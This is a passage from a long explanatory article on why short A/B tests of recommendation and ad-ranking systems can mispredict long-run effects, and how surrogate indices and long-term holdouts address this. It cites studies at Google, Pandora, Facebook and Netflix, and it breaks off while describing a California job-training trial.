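# Extrapolating from short experiments to the effects of systems optimized at scale

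## What a short experiment measures and what deployment changes

Companies that run search engines, video apps, social networks and chatbots constantly change their products, and many use A/B tests to decide which changes to keep. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users of a live service to two or more versions and compares what the groups do. A typical test lasts from a few days to a few weeks and covers a small share of users. The company then gives the winning version to everyone, often for years. Extrapolation here means using the test results to predict what that version will do to all users over the longer period.

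Take a video app with 100 million users. Its ranking algorithm is the program that decides which video each person sees next, and the engineers have written a new one. For a week the company gives the new ranking to one million users, 1% of the total, and compares them with another million who keep the old one. People with the new ranking watch 40.8 minutes a day and people with the old one watch 40.0. The company concludes that the new ranking raises watch time by 2% and switches everybody over. (The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is ordinary.)

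### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

Each user in the test has two possible watch times, Y(1) under the new ranking and Y(0) under the old, which statisticians call potential outcomes. The difference, Y(1) − Y(0), is the effect of the new ranking on that user. Nobody can observe it, because each user gets only one ranking at a time. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all the users in the test, and random assignment makes it possible to estimate.

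*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) defines a randomized experiment as one in which the researcher controls who gets what, and the assignment does not depend on any characteristic of the people, observed or unobserved. If the app had let users opt in to the new ranking, keen users would have opted in, and they would have watched more under either ranking. Random assignment puts keen users, insomniacs and people with slow phones into both groups in roughly equal proportions, so the difference between the groups' averages gives an estimate of the average effect.

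Deaton and Cartwright (2018) stress in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that this needs remarkably few assumptions. The company needs no theory of why people watch videos, and the effect can differ from user to user. But the result holds only for the mean. A gain of 0.8 minutes could mean that every user watched 0.8 minutes more, or that a tenth of users watched 17 minutes more while everyone else watched a minute less. The estimate is also unbiased only in the sense that it would be right on average if the lottery were repeated many times. Any single test can be off, though large groups keep the likely error small.

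### Why a valid test answers a narrow question

A test has internal validity if it correctly estimates the effect for the people in it. It has external validity if the result holds for other people, places, times, treatments and outcomes. The economist Charles Manski, quoted in *External Validity* (2015), gives the definition closest to the app's problem. He calls an experiment externally valid if the treatment group's outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes of an actual program, which for the app is the launch.

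Random assignment does nothing to guarantee this. Deaton and Cartwright explain why using support factors, the conditions a cause needs to produce its effect. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic cannot improve health where no clinic functions. The new ranking also has support factors, such as a stock of good videos and an audience that has not yet tired of them, and the test measured its effect under that week's conditions. Deaton and Cartwright also use Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience that the farmer's arrival means food, until the morning he wrings its neck. A randomized trial would have led the chicken to the same belief, because it had good evidence but did not understand how the farm worked.

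The app's test measures how one week of the new ranking affected the watch time of one million people while nearly everyone else kept the old one. The launch decision depends on the global treatment effect, the difference between a world where everyone gets the new ranking and one where nobody does. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, argues more generally that the causal claims people care about are seldom about the population in the study.

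### Five differences between the test and the deployment

After launch, the ranking runs for longer than it did in the test, reaches everyone and retrains on data it helped produce. Its developers also keep optimizing it for its objective, and it serves users and runs in months that the test did not include. Each of these changes undermines a different assumption used to extrapolate from the test.

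Treating a week's result as a year's result assumes that the effect stays constant, but it may grow or reverse. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a nine-week test of podcast recommendations and warns that early metrics might severely underestimate the long-term impact, since the rewards of a good recommendation take many weeks to arrive. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a test shows better retention although the new algorithm permanently damages it. For example, suppose 500 devoted users return each week with probability 98% under the old ranking and 96% under the new, while 500 casual users return with probability 50% under the old and 60% under the new. After one week the new ranking has kept 780 people and the old one 740. By week four the old ranking is slightly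 ahead, and after 20 weeks it has about 334 users left against 221. The order reverses because retention compounds each week and most casual users soon leave under either ranking, so the long-term result depends mainly on the devoted users.

**More people.** The difference between the two groups equals the global treatment effect only if one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users received, a condition called the no-interference assumption. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its failure with a power grid. If experimenters put a surge of demand on a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing happens. If they put it on many, the whole grid goes down, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the two groups look alike, so the comparison wrongly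 suggests that surges are harmless.

Changes in prices and supply can have the same result. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) describes a test in Seattle in which a small group of Uber riders with $5 coupons took enough extra rides to cover the cost of the discount. When Uber extended the coupons to a larger group, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell overall. On the video app, creators would be the ones to respond. In *Randomized Experiments Can't Always Detect Equilibrium Effects*, the blogger squidgetx imagines a feed that starts to favour video because the existing videos are good. Once the change reaches everybody, publishers make bad videos to get the extra exposure. The test could measure only the effect of "having Z [the new ranking] when most people have not-Z", and with 1% of users on the new ranking, no creator has much reason to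 react.

**Retraining.** Ranking algorithms learn from what users click and watch, and both arms of a test often learn from the same data. This violates a simple comparison's assumption that the two systems are fixed and separate. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which the treatment group got more recently published content. The control group began to consume more of it too, even though its algorithm was unchanged, because the treatment group's clicks had entered its training data.

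The launch changes the data again. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write D(π) for the mix of users, items and behaviour that settles once a ranking π runs everywhere. The effect of a launch is the difference between how the new ranking performs under D(π₁) and how the old one performs under D(π₀). A 1% test instead measures both under conditions shaped by both rankings but close to D(π₀). They expect tests to underestimate new versions for this reason. At Roblox, the gaming platform where they work, a thumbnail redesign that looked neutral in two rounds of testing showed a positive lift after each launch, and several ranking changes also did better after launch than before. They give no figures, so these cases make the mechanism plausible but don't show how large the effect is.

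When deploying a model changes the data it later encounters, researchers call this performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020). Retraining can settle on a model that is the best fit for the data it induces, but that doesn't establish whether users are better off. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes two ways a recommender can change its data. It can change who uses the service, for instance by driving moderate readers away, and it can change what a given user likes.

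**Stronger optimization.** A company that uses watch time to decide what to launch assumes that watch time will still indicate whatever it indicated during the test. Between the two rankings tested, more watch time may well have meant more enjoyment. But a system that searches thousands of rankings for the highest watch time can find one that increases watch time without increasing enjoyment.

**A different population or period.** The app's 1% is a random sample of its own users, and Deaton and Cartwright accept extrapolation from a random sample to its population, except where people's outcomes change other people's behaviour. But next year's users are a different population, so to extrapolate to them the company has to assume that whatever makes the effect larger or smaller will be distributed as before. Analysts can reweight a result to match a new mix of ages or countries, but not to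 account for something they did not measure or a condition that never occurred during the test.

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings about a fast-changing internet lose their value quickly. He calls this a problem of temporal validity, which is external validity where the target setting is in the future. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, suggests that his conclusions may be too pessimistic for practice. Much depends on how willing the analyst is to make assumptions. Assuming that users stay roughly the same carries little risk for a mature app over the next month, but a great deal for a new kind of product over three years.

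### Testing a version and optimizing an objective

Stronger optimization differs in kind from the other four changes. A vaccine trial gives every participant in the vaccine group the same substance, which the health service later buys. An A/B test likewise evaluates one fixed version. An optimizer uses test results to choose the next version, so the company ends up deploying a version that did not exist when the first test ran. Companies usually experiment this way. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the vast majority of private-sector experiments as attempts to optimize a metric, and names this as one of the main ways they differ from scientific experiments.

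*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that reads the results of each test and writes the next recommendation strategy. It went through five versions in eight days, testing each for one or two days on 10% of traffic. The target was the total value of goods sold, and the measured gain rose from 1.1% for the first version to 4.8% for the fifth. Between the third version and the fifth, the gain in the number of orders shrank from 2.7% to 1.1%. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern is what one would expect from a system that targets sales value, with the extra money coming increasingly from more expensive purchases. The system stayed within its limits on other metrics, such as watch time, but such limits can only catch harms that someone has thought to measure and that appear within two days.

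Choosing the version with the highest estimated gain also tends to overstate that gain, because the winner is on average both good and lucky. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses this as an inequality in which the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true value. Suppose the video app tests five rankings that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The best of the five will still show an average gain of about 1.2 percentage points. This bias is called the winner's curse, and a fresh test of the winner removes it.

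A new test does not show what the optimizer will do next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) observes that every recommender influences what its users like to some degree. A week-long test mostly measures how well a ranking suits the tastes users already had. A system that optimizes engagement over months can also raise engagement by changing those tastes, and in the paper's simulation such a system drove users' preferences toward a single point. To measure that effect, the company would have to randomize the objective instead of the version. It would give two groups systems with different objectives, train each system only on its own group's data, and wait. Zheng and Zhao recommend keeping the training data separate but concede that this can be prohibitively expensive at scale. Even with this design, creators would still face a mixture of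 both systems.

### Errors of size and errors of sign

An extrapolation can get the size or direction of an effect wrong. If the app's 2% gain is really 1%, the launch still helps watch time, and the company chose correctly if it only had to choose between two rankings. But if the new ranking needs servers that are worth buying only for a gain of at least 1.5%, the company should have kept the old one. Size also matters when choosing which projects to fund and when weighing extra watch time against extra complaints.

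*When Does Interference Matter?* (Johari, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a marketplace where customers compete for a limited stock of listings. If a change pushes bookings in the same direction however many listings are free, the ordinary test overstates the effect but keeps its intended false-alarm rate, and it detects real effects more often than a test with the bias removed. Correcting the bias can therefore make the launch decision worse. If the change raises bookings when listings are plentiful and lowers them when they are scarce, the ordinary test can perform arbitrarily badly. In either case, a company that wants to weigh the benefit against the cost needs the corrected estimate.

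Getting the sign of an effect wrong reverses the decision about whether to launch. The error does more harm in an optimizer because each new version starts from the last one, so a measure that has the wrong sign sends the whole sequence in the wrong direction. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* reports that the effects of changes tested at Netflix cluster around zero. A bias that would hardly matter for a large effect can therefore turn a small loss into an apparent gain.

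Li and colleagues identify when sharing training data between test groups makes the worse of two algorithms look better. The test still ranks the algorithms correctly if the worse one's fault is trying too many uncertain options. It ranks them wrongly if the worse one sticks to early favourites and never learns about the alternatives, because pooled data lets that algorithm learn from the other group's experiments, which it can't do once it runs alone. Li and colleagues propose that companies check overall results as they widen a rollout. If results get worse as more traffic goes to the apparent winner, the test probably ranked the algorithms wrongly. This check detects only damage that appears during the rollout, so it would miss a harm that takes a year to build up.

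## Search ads and notifications, where effects grew or reversed with time

A few companies have kept experiments running for months or years, which lets researchers compare early and later results from the same test. The short-run effect is the difference between the groups over a typical test of up to a few weeks. The long-run effect is the difference after months or years, once users have learned and adjusted. Many of the best-documented cases concern advertising, because a service that shows more ads earns more money the same day, while its users may take a year to react.

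### How Google measured ads blindness

Google earns money when people click on the ads in its search results. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which is called ads blindness, while seeing good ads makes people more willing to click, which Google's researchers call ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, explains how Google separated this slow change in users from the immediate effect of showing different ads.

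Running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not isolate what users learned, because the immediate effect of the ads also changes with the season and with other updates to the search engine, sometimes by more than the learned effect. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models, so they changed the experiment. After showing the two groups different ads for several months, Google shows both the same ads and measures the difference that remains, in what the researchers call a post-period. Because people were assigned to the groups at random and everyone now sees the same kind of page, any remaining difference beyond random error comes from what people learned from the earlier ads.

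Suppose the old page has two ads and users click each one 5% of the time, which makes 10 clicks per 100 searches. A new page has three ads, weaker on average, and users click each one 4% of the time, which makes 12. The new page starts with a gain of 20%. After 90 days Google gives both groups the old page. The control group still clicks each ad 5% of the time, but the group that had three ads now clicks only 4.125% of the time, a drop of 17.5%. If the same drop applies on the three-ad page, that page now gets 12 × 0.825 = 9.9 clicks per 100 searches, and the gain has become a small loss. (These numbers are invented.)

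A post-period measures users' learning only after the treatment has ended. To measure it during the treatment, Google added another group, using cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a browser. Every day, Google draws a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally sees the old page, and shows them the new page for that day. These users see the same three ads as the long-running treatment group but aren't used to them. On day 90 of the example, that day's group clicks each ad 4% of the time and the long-running group 3.3%, again a drop of 17.5%.

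Google followed ten changes to ad load (the number of ads) and ad ranking in this way. Users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, close to an exponential curve. One way to write such a curve is L(t) = L∞ × (1 − 2^(−t/h)), where L(t) is the learned change after t days, L∞ is the eventual change and h is the number of days it takes to get halfway there. The ten curves ended at different levels, but a common learning rate fitted them reasonably well. With an eventual drop of 20% and a halfway point at 30 days, the example develops like this:

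| Time on the new page | Learned drop in clicking | Clicks per 100 searches | Change from the old page |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | 12.0 | +20% |
| Day 14 | 5.5% | 11.3 | +13% |
| Day 90 | 17.5% | 9.9 | −1% |
| Eventually | 20% | 9.6 | −4% |

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that both blindness and sightedness were driven by the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Quality includes how relevant an ad is and how good its landing page is. Google can measure both in a short test, so it built a model that predicts the long-run effect from them. Each data point required a study of about three months, so the model had few of them. Changes to the design of the search page were also much harder to model than changes to the ads.

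In 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks ads in its auction to include the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Google extended one of these launches to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks, according to the 2015 paper, which the blogger Gwern quotes in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*. It compared each weekly cohort with a holdout, a random group of users who stayed on the old version. The click rate in each cohort jumped at once, because the remaining ads were better, and then kept climbing as users learned. Gwern points out that the paper doesn't show how much of the gain came from more clicking and how much came from more searching or fewer users leaving. Google also had only an estimate that it would earn more in the long run, and experiments that randomize users can't measure how advertisers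 will respond.

### Ad load on Pandora, LinkedIn and Facebook

The internet radio service Pandora tested ad load on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine treatment groups, whose music Pandora interrupted three, four or six times an hour for an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads. Advertisers did not fill every slot, so the group with the lightest load heard about 2.7 ads an hour and the group with the heaviest about 5.0.

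In the final month, the group with the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8% more. The gap widened for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. The first estimates come from a period when Pandora was still phasing in the ads. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) takes two months as the starting point and reports that effects could be more than twice as large after a year.

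About 40% of the lost listening came from people who did not use Pandora at all in the final month. Another 42% came from active listeners who used it on fewer days, and 18% came from shorter listening per day of use. A week-long test could detect shorter sessions, but it would miss most of the people who gradually stop listening over a year. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilize, while the effect on paid subscriptions stabilized in under six months, so the right length for a test depends on the outcome as well as the service.

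LinkedIn found much less growth. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) used Google's design with member accounts in place of cookies. For each ad density, about a million members always got that density, while members of a much larger group got it 0.42% of the time and the normal feed otherwise. After three months, the learned effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate effects. Yan and colleagues suggest that feed ads are probably less intrusive than audio ads. They also report that most of the learned effects were still changing at three months. Pandora's kept changing for at least nine months beyond that point.

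A much longer test at Facebook found no sign that ads had made users value the service less. For nine years Facebook showed no ads in the news feeds of a random group of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, then measured how much money people would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. Across 53,083 users they found no significant difference between those with and without ads. The comparison could have missed people who hated the ads and had already left. But slides on the same experiment show that the two groups had been members for similar lengths of time, which suggests that neither had lost users faster. The result is compatible with Pandora's, since people may spend a little less time on a service and still want to keep it about as much.

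### Results that changed sign

Pandora's early result was too small but had the right sign. In a sign reversal, one of the short-run and long-run effects is positive and the other is negative. *Evaluating for the Long Term* grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them considered reversals rare and thought the public literature overstates the problem because reversals are more interesting. Sigerson and colleagues name some exceptions, including changes to the quality or relevance of what users see.

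In one experiment, Facebook sent some users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance, and at first these users spent less time on Facebook. The data scientists kept the experiment going for a year because they suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use the app more. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), one of them recalls that usage gradually recovered, and that after a year the users with fewer notifications were using Facebook more. The team believed that people who were interrupted less opened the app more often on their own.

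Facebook's ranking formula penalizes low-quality posts, including clickbait and links to ad farms, which are sites that exist mainly to display ads. Facebook also tested a feed with fewer of these penalties on a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Facebook document from 2019 for this result. After two years, the same users were less active than users with the full set of penalties.

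Some time before 2018, YouTube made the opposite change and demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A company that decided at three weeks on watch time alone would have dropped the change. Cunningham and colleagues take the late results for both Facebook and YouTube from books and don't give their size or margin of error, so these cases are better evidence that reversals happen than of how large they are.

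Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results in an experiment published in 2013. Sigerson and colleagues quote its finding that users put more effort into refining their queries but "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently". A company that measured success by the number of searches would have seen an improvement at first. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) use this pattern in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* to show why the number of searches is a poor guide to a search engine's long-term value.

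### Why the early and late effects differ

The total that a company cares about is usually a product of several quantities that change at different speeds. Yan and colleagues write LinkedIn's ad revenue, in slightly simplified form, as

revenue = visits × ads per visit × clicks per ad × price per click.

LinkedIn can change the number of ads per visit overnight. Members take weeks or months to change how often they click and visit, and advertisers adjust what they pay at their own pace. A change to Bing can also have both immediate and delayed effects on the number of searches. Suppose worse results make people type 10% more queries for each thing they want to know, but eventually lead them to look up 12% fewer things on Bing. The number of searches first rises by 10% and ends about 3% below its old level, since 1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97.

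Novelty makes some early effects larger than the lasting ones, because people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest. When Pinterest tested badges, the alerts that draw attention to an app, daily users rose 7% soon after the start, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. One platform at the workshop discards the first few days of data for this reason, although other participants doubted that novelty would often change a decision.

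User learning takes longer, and its speed depends on how often people visit. LinkedIn's daily users settled into new clicking habits quickly, while members who had not visited in the past month changed gradually and eventually caught up. Frequent users are the most likely to show up during a week-long test, so the result can look stable before most of the people who still have something to learn have visited.

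Loss of trust explains why reversals are more common when quality changes. A misleading headline gets its click before the reader finds out that the article is bad, so the platform gains a click first and loses visits later. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that platforms have kept more users by adding predictions of quality to predictions of engagement. But he also observes that nudity, hate speech and partisan speech typically make people more likely to return. If a company measures only usage, testing such content for two years instead of two weeks may just make it more confident that the content "works".

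Users leaving is often the slowest process, and it changes the mix of people who remain. The model in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* also includes new users joining as others leave. The service is in a steady state when as many users of each type join as leave. A new ranking upsets that balance, so a test soon after the change measures the service while it is still moving to a new steady state.

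In the paper's worked case, the old ranking gives half of new arrivals recommendations of quality 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the other half 0.25. The new ranking lowers quality to 0.70 for the first group and raises it to 0.44 for the second. The equations imply that a one-period test will show higher average quality (0.637 against 0.625) and fewer departures (13.6% of users against 14.1%). In the new steady state, however, the service has about 3.5% fewer users, and average quality has fallen to 0.611. Users in the first group stay longer, so they make up three quarters of the audience under the old ranking. The most loyal of them stayed for 16 periods on average under the old ranking and stay for 13.5 under the new one, but only the first few of these extra departures happen during a one-period test.

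This model is deliberately simple and doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But workshop participants reported that the effect of a ranking change on a social network's daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along a curve like Google's, a one-week test captures only about 15% of the final effect. Subscription services can face an additional delay, because people who have decided to leave may wait until their next renewal date.

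### What can go wrong in a long experiment

Long experiments have errors of their own, and Dmitriev and colleagues warn that these can account for more of the result than the change being tested. Lost cookies are one source of error, because someone who deletes a cookie looks like a new user, and the system may put that person in the other group. In a test with two equal groups, half of the people who lose a cookie will switch groups. If 40% of users lose one during the test, about a fifth of each original group will have seen both versions, which pulls the measured difference toward zero. Analysts can limit the comparison to people who kept their cookies, but those people may not be typical.

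Hohnhold and colleagues thought it unlikely that their findings were an artefact of long-lived cookies, because ad quality predicted the learned effects and a fault in the cookies would probably not vary with ad quality. They also found that larger changes in treatment produced larger effects. Pandora and LinkedIn avoided much of the problem by assigning accounts, rather than cookies, to groups.

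Survivorship bias arises when a change drives away the people who dislike it most, leaving a group that seems to mind it less. Of the 34.4 million listeners in Pandora's main analysis, only 14.1 million were active in the final month. Goli and colleagues therefore included everyone in their estimate of total listening, counting zero hours for people who had stopped. Their breakdown into fewer days and shorter listening is less reliable, because part of it compares only people who were still active. They got similar results with a method that follows the same listeners over time, but they don't rule out some remaining bias.

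The treatment can also change during the experiment. Pandora's groups differed more in December than in January because advertisers bought more of the available slots before Christmas. If a company keeps updating its product, a two-year holdout may compare the old version with a series of new ones, and nobody can tell from the total effect what each update caused. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, especially when the effects are clearly harmful, so the tests that run for years are a poor sample of the changes companies try.

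Gwern tested banner ads on a personal website in 2017 by switching them on and off in random two-day blocks. Gwern randomized days instead of visitors to include indirect effects, such as readers sharing fewer links, which a comparison of individual visitors would miss. The code read the date from each visitor's browser, so some visitors in other time zones saw ads on days meant to be ad-free. After correcting for this contamination, Gwern estimated that showing ads to everyone would reduce the site's traffic by 14%.

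Running a holdout for longer does not capture indirect effects of this kind either. Facebook's two-year holdout could not measure how publishers would respond if everyone's feed lost the clickbait penalties. Removing the penalties for everyone would probably have done more damage than the holdout measured.

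## How often short tests at Netflix led to the right decision

The reversals at Facebook, YouTube and Bing were written up because someone found them interesting, so they can't show how often short tests mislead. Measuring that requires a large set of tests, each with an early and a late result. Netflix published such a comparison in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which covers 200 tests of the algorithms that personalize what each member sees. The tests had 1,098 arms in total, where an arm is a group of members who all get the same version.

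For each arm, Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect on the average daily value of a metric over 63 days. They also predicted this effect from the first 14 days alone, using a formula fitted to data from before the test or from a similar test. They classified both the measured and the predicted effect as significantly positive, significantly negative or not significant. The two classifications matched about 95% of the time.

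Suppose Netflix launches every version with a significantly positive result. Using the two-week predictions, it would launch 65% of the versions it would launch using the two-month results. Of the versions it would launch based on the predictions, 79% had a significantly positive effect at two months. The other 21% had no significant effect, and none had a significantly negative one.

The short tests missed a third of the good versions, but a company that tests for two weeks instead of two months can run up to four times as many tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 50% more tests would make up for the missed launches. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones and take few resources to test, and that the gains from separate launches add up. If these assumptions hold, short tests are the better policy even though each one is less reliable.

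*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to compare launch rules by their estimated total effect on the company's main long-term metric. The comparison led Netflix to adopt a new short-run metric, which it has since computed for 257 tests.

### Why agreement on decisions is a low bar

About 79% of the Netflix arms had no significant effect at two months, so calling every arm ineffective without looking at the data would have matched the two-month results 79% of the time. The 95% figure should be compared with that baseline. It also doesn't quite fit the paper's other numbers. The two-week predictions showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of arms, so they must differ from the two-month results for at least 7.5% of arms and can agree on at most 92.5%. The figures of 65 and 79 out of 100 are more informative because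 they leave out the many arms that wouldn't be launched under either method.

The early and late results also share data, since the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63. If one arm happens to contain more keen viewers, both of its results will be higher. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simulated example of how much this shared luck can make a proxy, a quickly measured quantity used in place of the outcome that matters, look better than it is. The true effects on the proxy and on the long-term metric have a correlation of only 0.2, but the random errors in the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53.

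Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google then studied 307 real tests of a large recommendation system. After correcting for the shared errors, they estimated a correlation of 0.30 between their best proxy and the true long-term effect. Under their statistical model, this implies that the proxy gives the right direction in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of these tests probably had effects close to zero, where getting the direction wrong matters little. The same proxy did much better on a score that considers only significant results and subtracts contradictions from agreements, reaching 0.67 out of a maximum of 1.

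Two results can also lead to the same decision even if they differ in size. A gain of 0.3% after two weeks and a gain of 1% after two months would both lead to a launch, so they would count as agreement. At Netflix the predictions were right on average, but there were more large errors than a normal distribution would produce.

Two months is also short compared with how long some of the changes described earlier took. Pandora's listeners, for example, were still reacting to extra ads after a year. The Netflix study is good evidence that, for changes to recommendations on a subscription service, results after two weeks predict results after two months. It leaves open whether they also predict results after two years.

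### What experts from 15 platforms reported

For a wider range of companies, the best available evidence is the August 2026 workshop paper by Sigerson and colleagues. The workshop's 26 participants discussed a typical problem: using seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users in six months. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, so the majority view that sign reversals are rare is based on extensive experience. The paper also cites a 2012 report by Microsoft researchers, who could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

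The participants said that, besides changes to content quality, reversals are more common with "hyper-monetization" in games and in some pricing tests. In hyper-monetization, a company makes more money from its players for a while and then loses them. Pricing tests at Airbnb are an example of the second case, since the best price for a night depends on how far ahead people book.

Participants also agreed that it is often hard to improve on the simplest forecast, which assumes that the long-run effect on a metric will equal the short-run effect. They expected this forecast to work poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products and for radical changes to existing products.

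Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time. So "rare" is a judgment by people who have seen many tests, most of which ended within weeks. A company that stops a test at week two will not find out whether the effect would have reversed in month six. However, at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or more, and the Netflix results agree with the experts' judgment. It seems reasonable to expect a well-run short test of an ordinary change to get the sign right, and to be much more careful with the kinds of change the participants named.

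### How a surrogate index works

A surrogate is a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome. A surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction of that outcome. Netflix's two-week forecast is a simple example that uses 14 daily values of a single metric. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which uses past data on both the short-run measures and the long-run outcome, and data from the new test on the short-run measures alone.

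Write S for a user's short-run measures, Y for the long-run outcome, and W for the version the user gets, with W = 1 for the new one and W = 0 for the old. (Athey and colleagues also include characteristics such as age, which are left out here.) The calculation has three steps:

1. In the past data, estimate μ(s) = E[Y | S = s], the average long-run outcome of people whose short-run measures were s.
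2. For each user in the new test, put that user's own measures into the formula to get a predicted outcome, μ(S).
3. Average the predictions in each arm and subtract. The estimated long-run effect is the average of μ(S) under the new version minus the average of μ(S) under the old.

Take the video app from the beginning, and suppose the company wants to know how many days a month people will use it in six months' time. The test lasts two weeks. Past data on users give this formula:

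predicted active days in month six = 3 + 1.5 × (active days in two weeks) − 0.2 × (videos abandoned per day)

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Active days in two weeks | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Videos abandoned per day | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Predicted active days in month six | 14.0 | 13.9 |

A company that looked only at active days would see a 2.5% gain and launch the new ranking. The index predicts a small loss, because in these invented data people who abandon many videos tend to gradually leave. The index can predict this reversal only because the company recorded abandoned videos and had seen their consequences before.

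The estimate equals the true long-run effect under three assumptions. One is that the test has no confounding, meaning that only the version makes the arms differ systematically. Random assignment ensures this.

Full mediation, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy, requires the version (W) to affect the long-run outcome (Y) only through the measures in the index (S), so that E[Y | S, W] = E[Y | S]. Two groups of users with the same active days and abandoned videos must have the same average activity in month six, whichever ranking they had. This fails if the new ranking annoys people in a way that neither measure picks up. It also fails if something unmeasured affects both the short-run measures and the outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time use the app often now and will probably use it often in six months. Part of the 1.5 in the formula then reflects free time, so an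 extra active day caused by the ranking adds fewer than 1.5 days later.

Workshop participants from media platforms doubted that they could ever remove this kind of bias. Sigerson and colleagues cite Pandora's ad experiment, where researchers compared the randomized result with estimates from non-experimental methods. Many of these estimates were biased, and some had the wrong sign.

The remaining assumption is comparability: the short-run measures predict the outcome in the new test just as they did in the past data. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that has always run informative ads, so people who click tend to buy. If it switches to clickbait, clicks go up but purchases don't, and an index based on clicks will still predict more sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, since people tricked into clicking soon leave.

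If all three assumptions hold, the average of μ(S) in each arm equals that arm's average long-run outcome, so the difference between the predictions is the long-run effect. But a company can't check full mediation or comparability with these two datasets, because the new test has no long-run outcomes yet and the past data don't record who got the new version. To check them, it needs at least some tests that it has run to the end.

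### When a better surrogate means a worse outcome

The worst kind of failure is the surrogate paradox, which medical researchers have studied for decades. A treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. People with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved the drug because it reduced the arrhythmias. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

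This kind of paradox can arise when the treatment does harm in a way that doesn't act through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a drug whose lethal toxicity grows in proportion to its benefit, so patients whose surrogate improves more don't live longer. A hidden factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome can have the same result.

The paradox can also arise when the treatment improves the surrogate for some people and changes the outcome for others, much as in the earlier example of casual and devoted users.

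### Job training in California and the Job Corps

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a trial whose long-run results were already known. In the late 1980s, a California program called Greater Avenues to Independence helped welfare recipients find work. The trial in Riverside County randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for nine years. Over that period, the program raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

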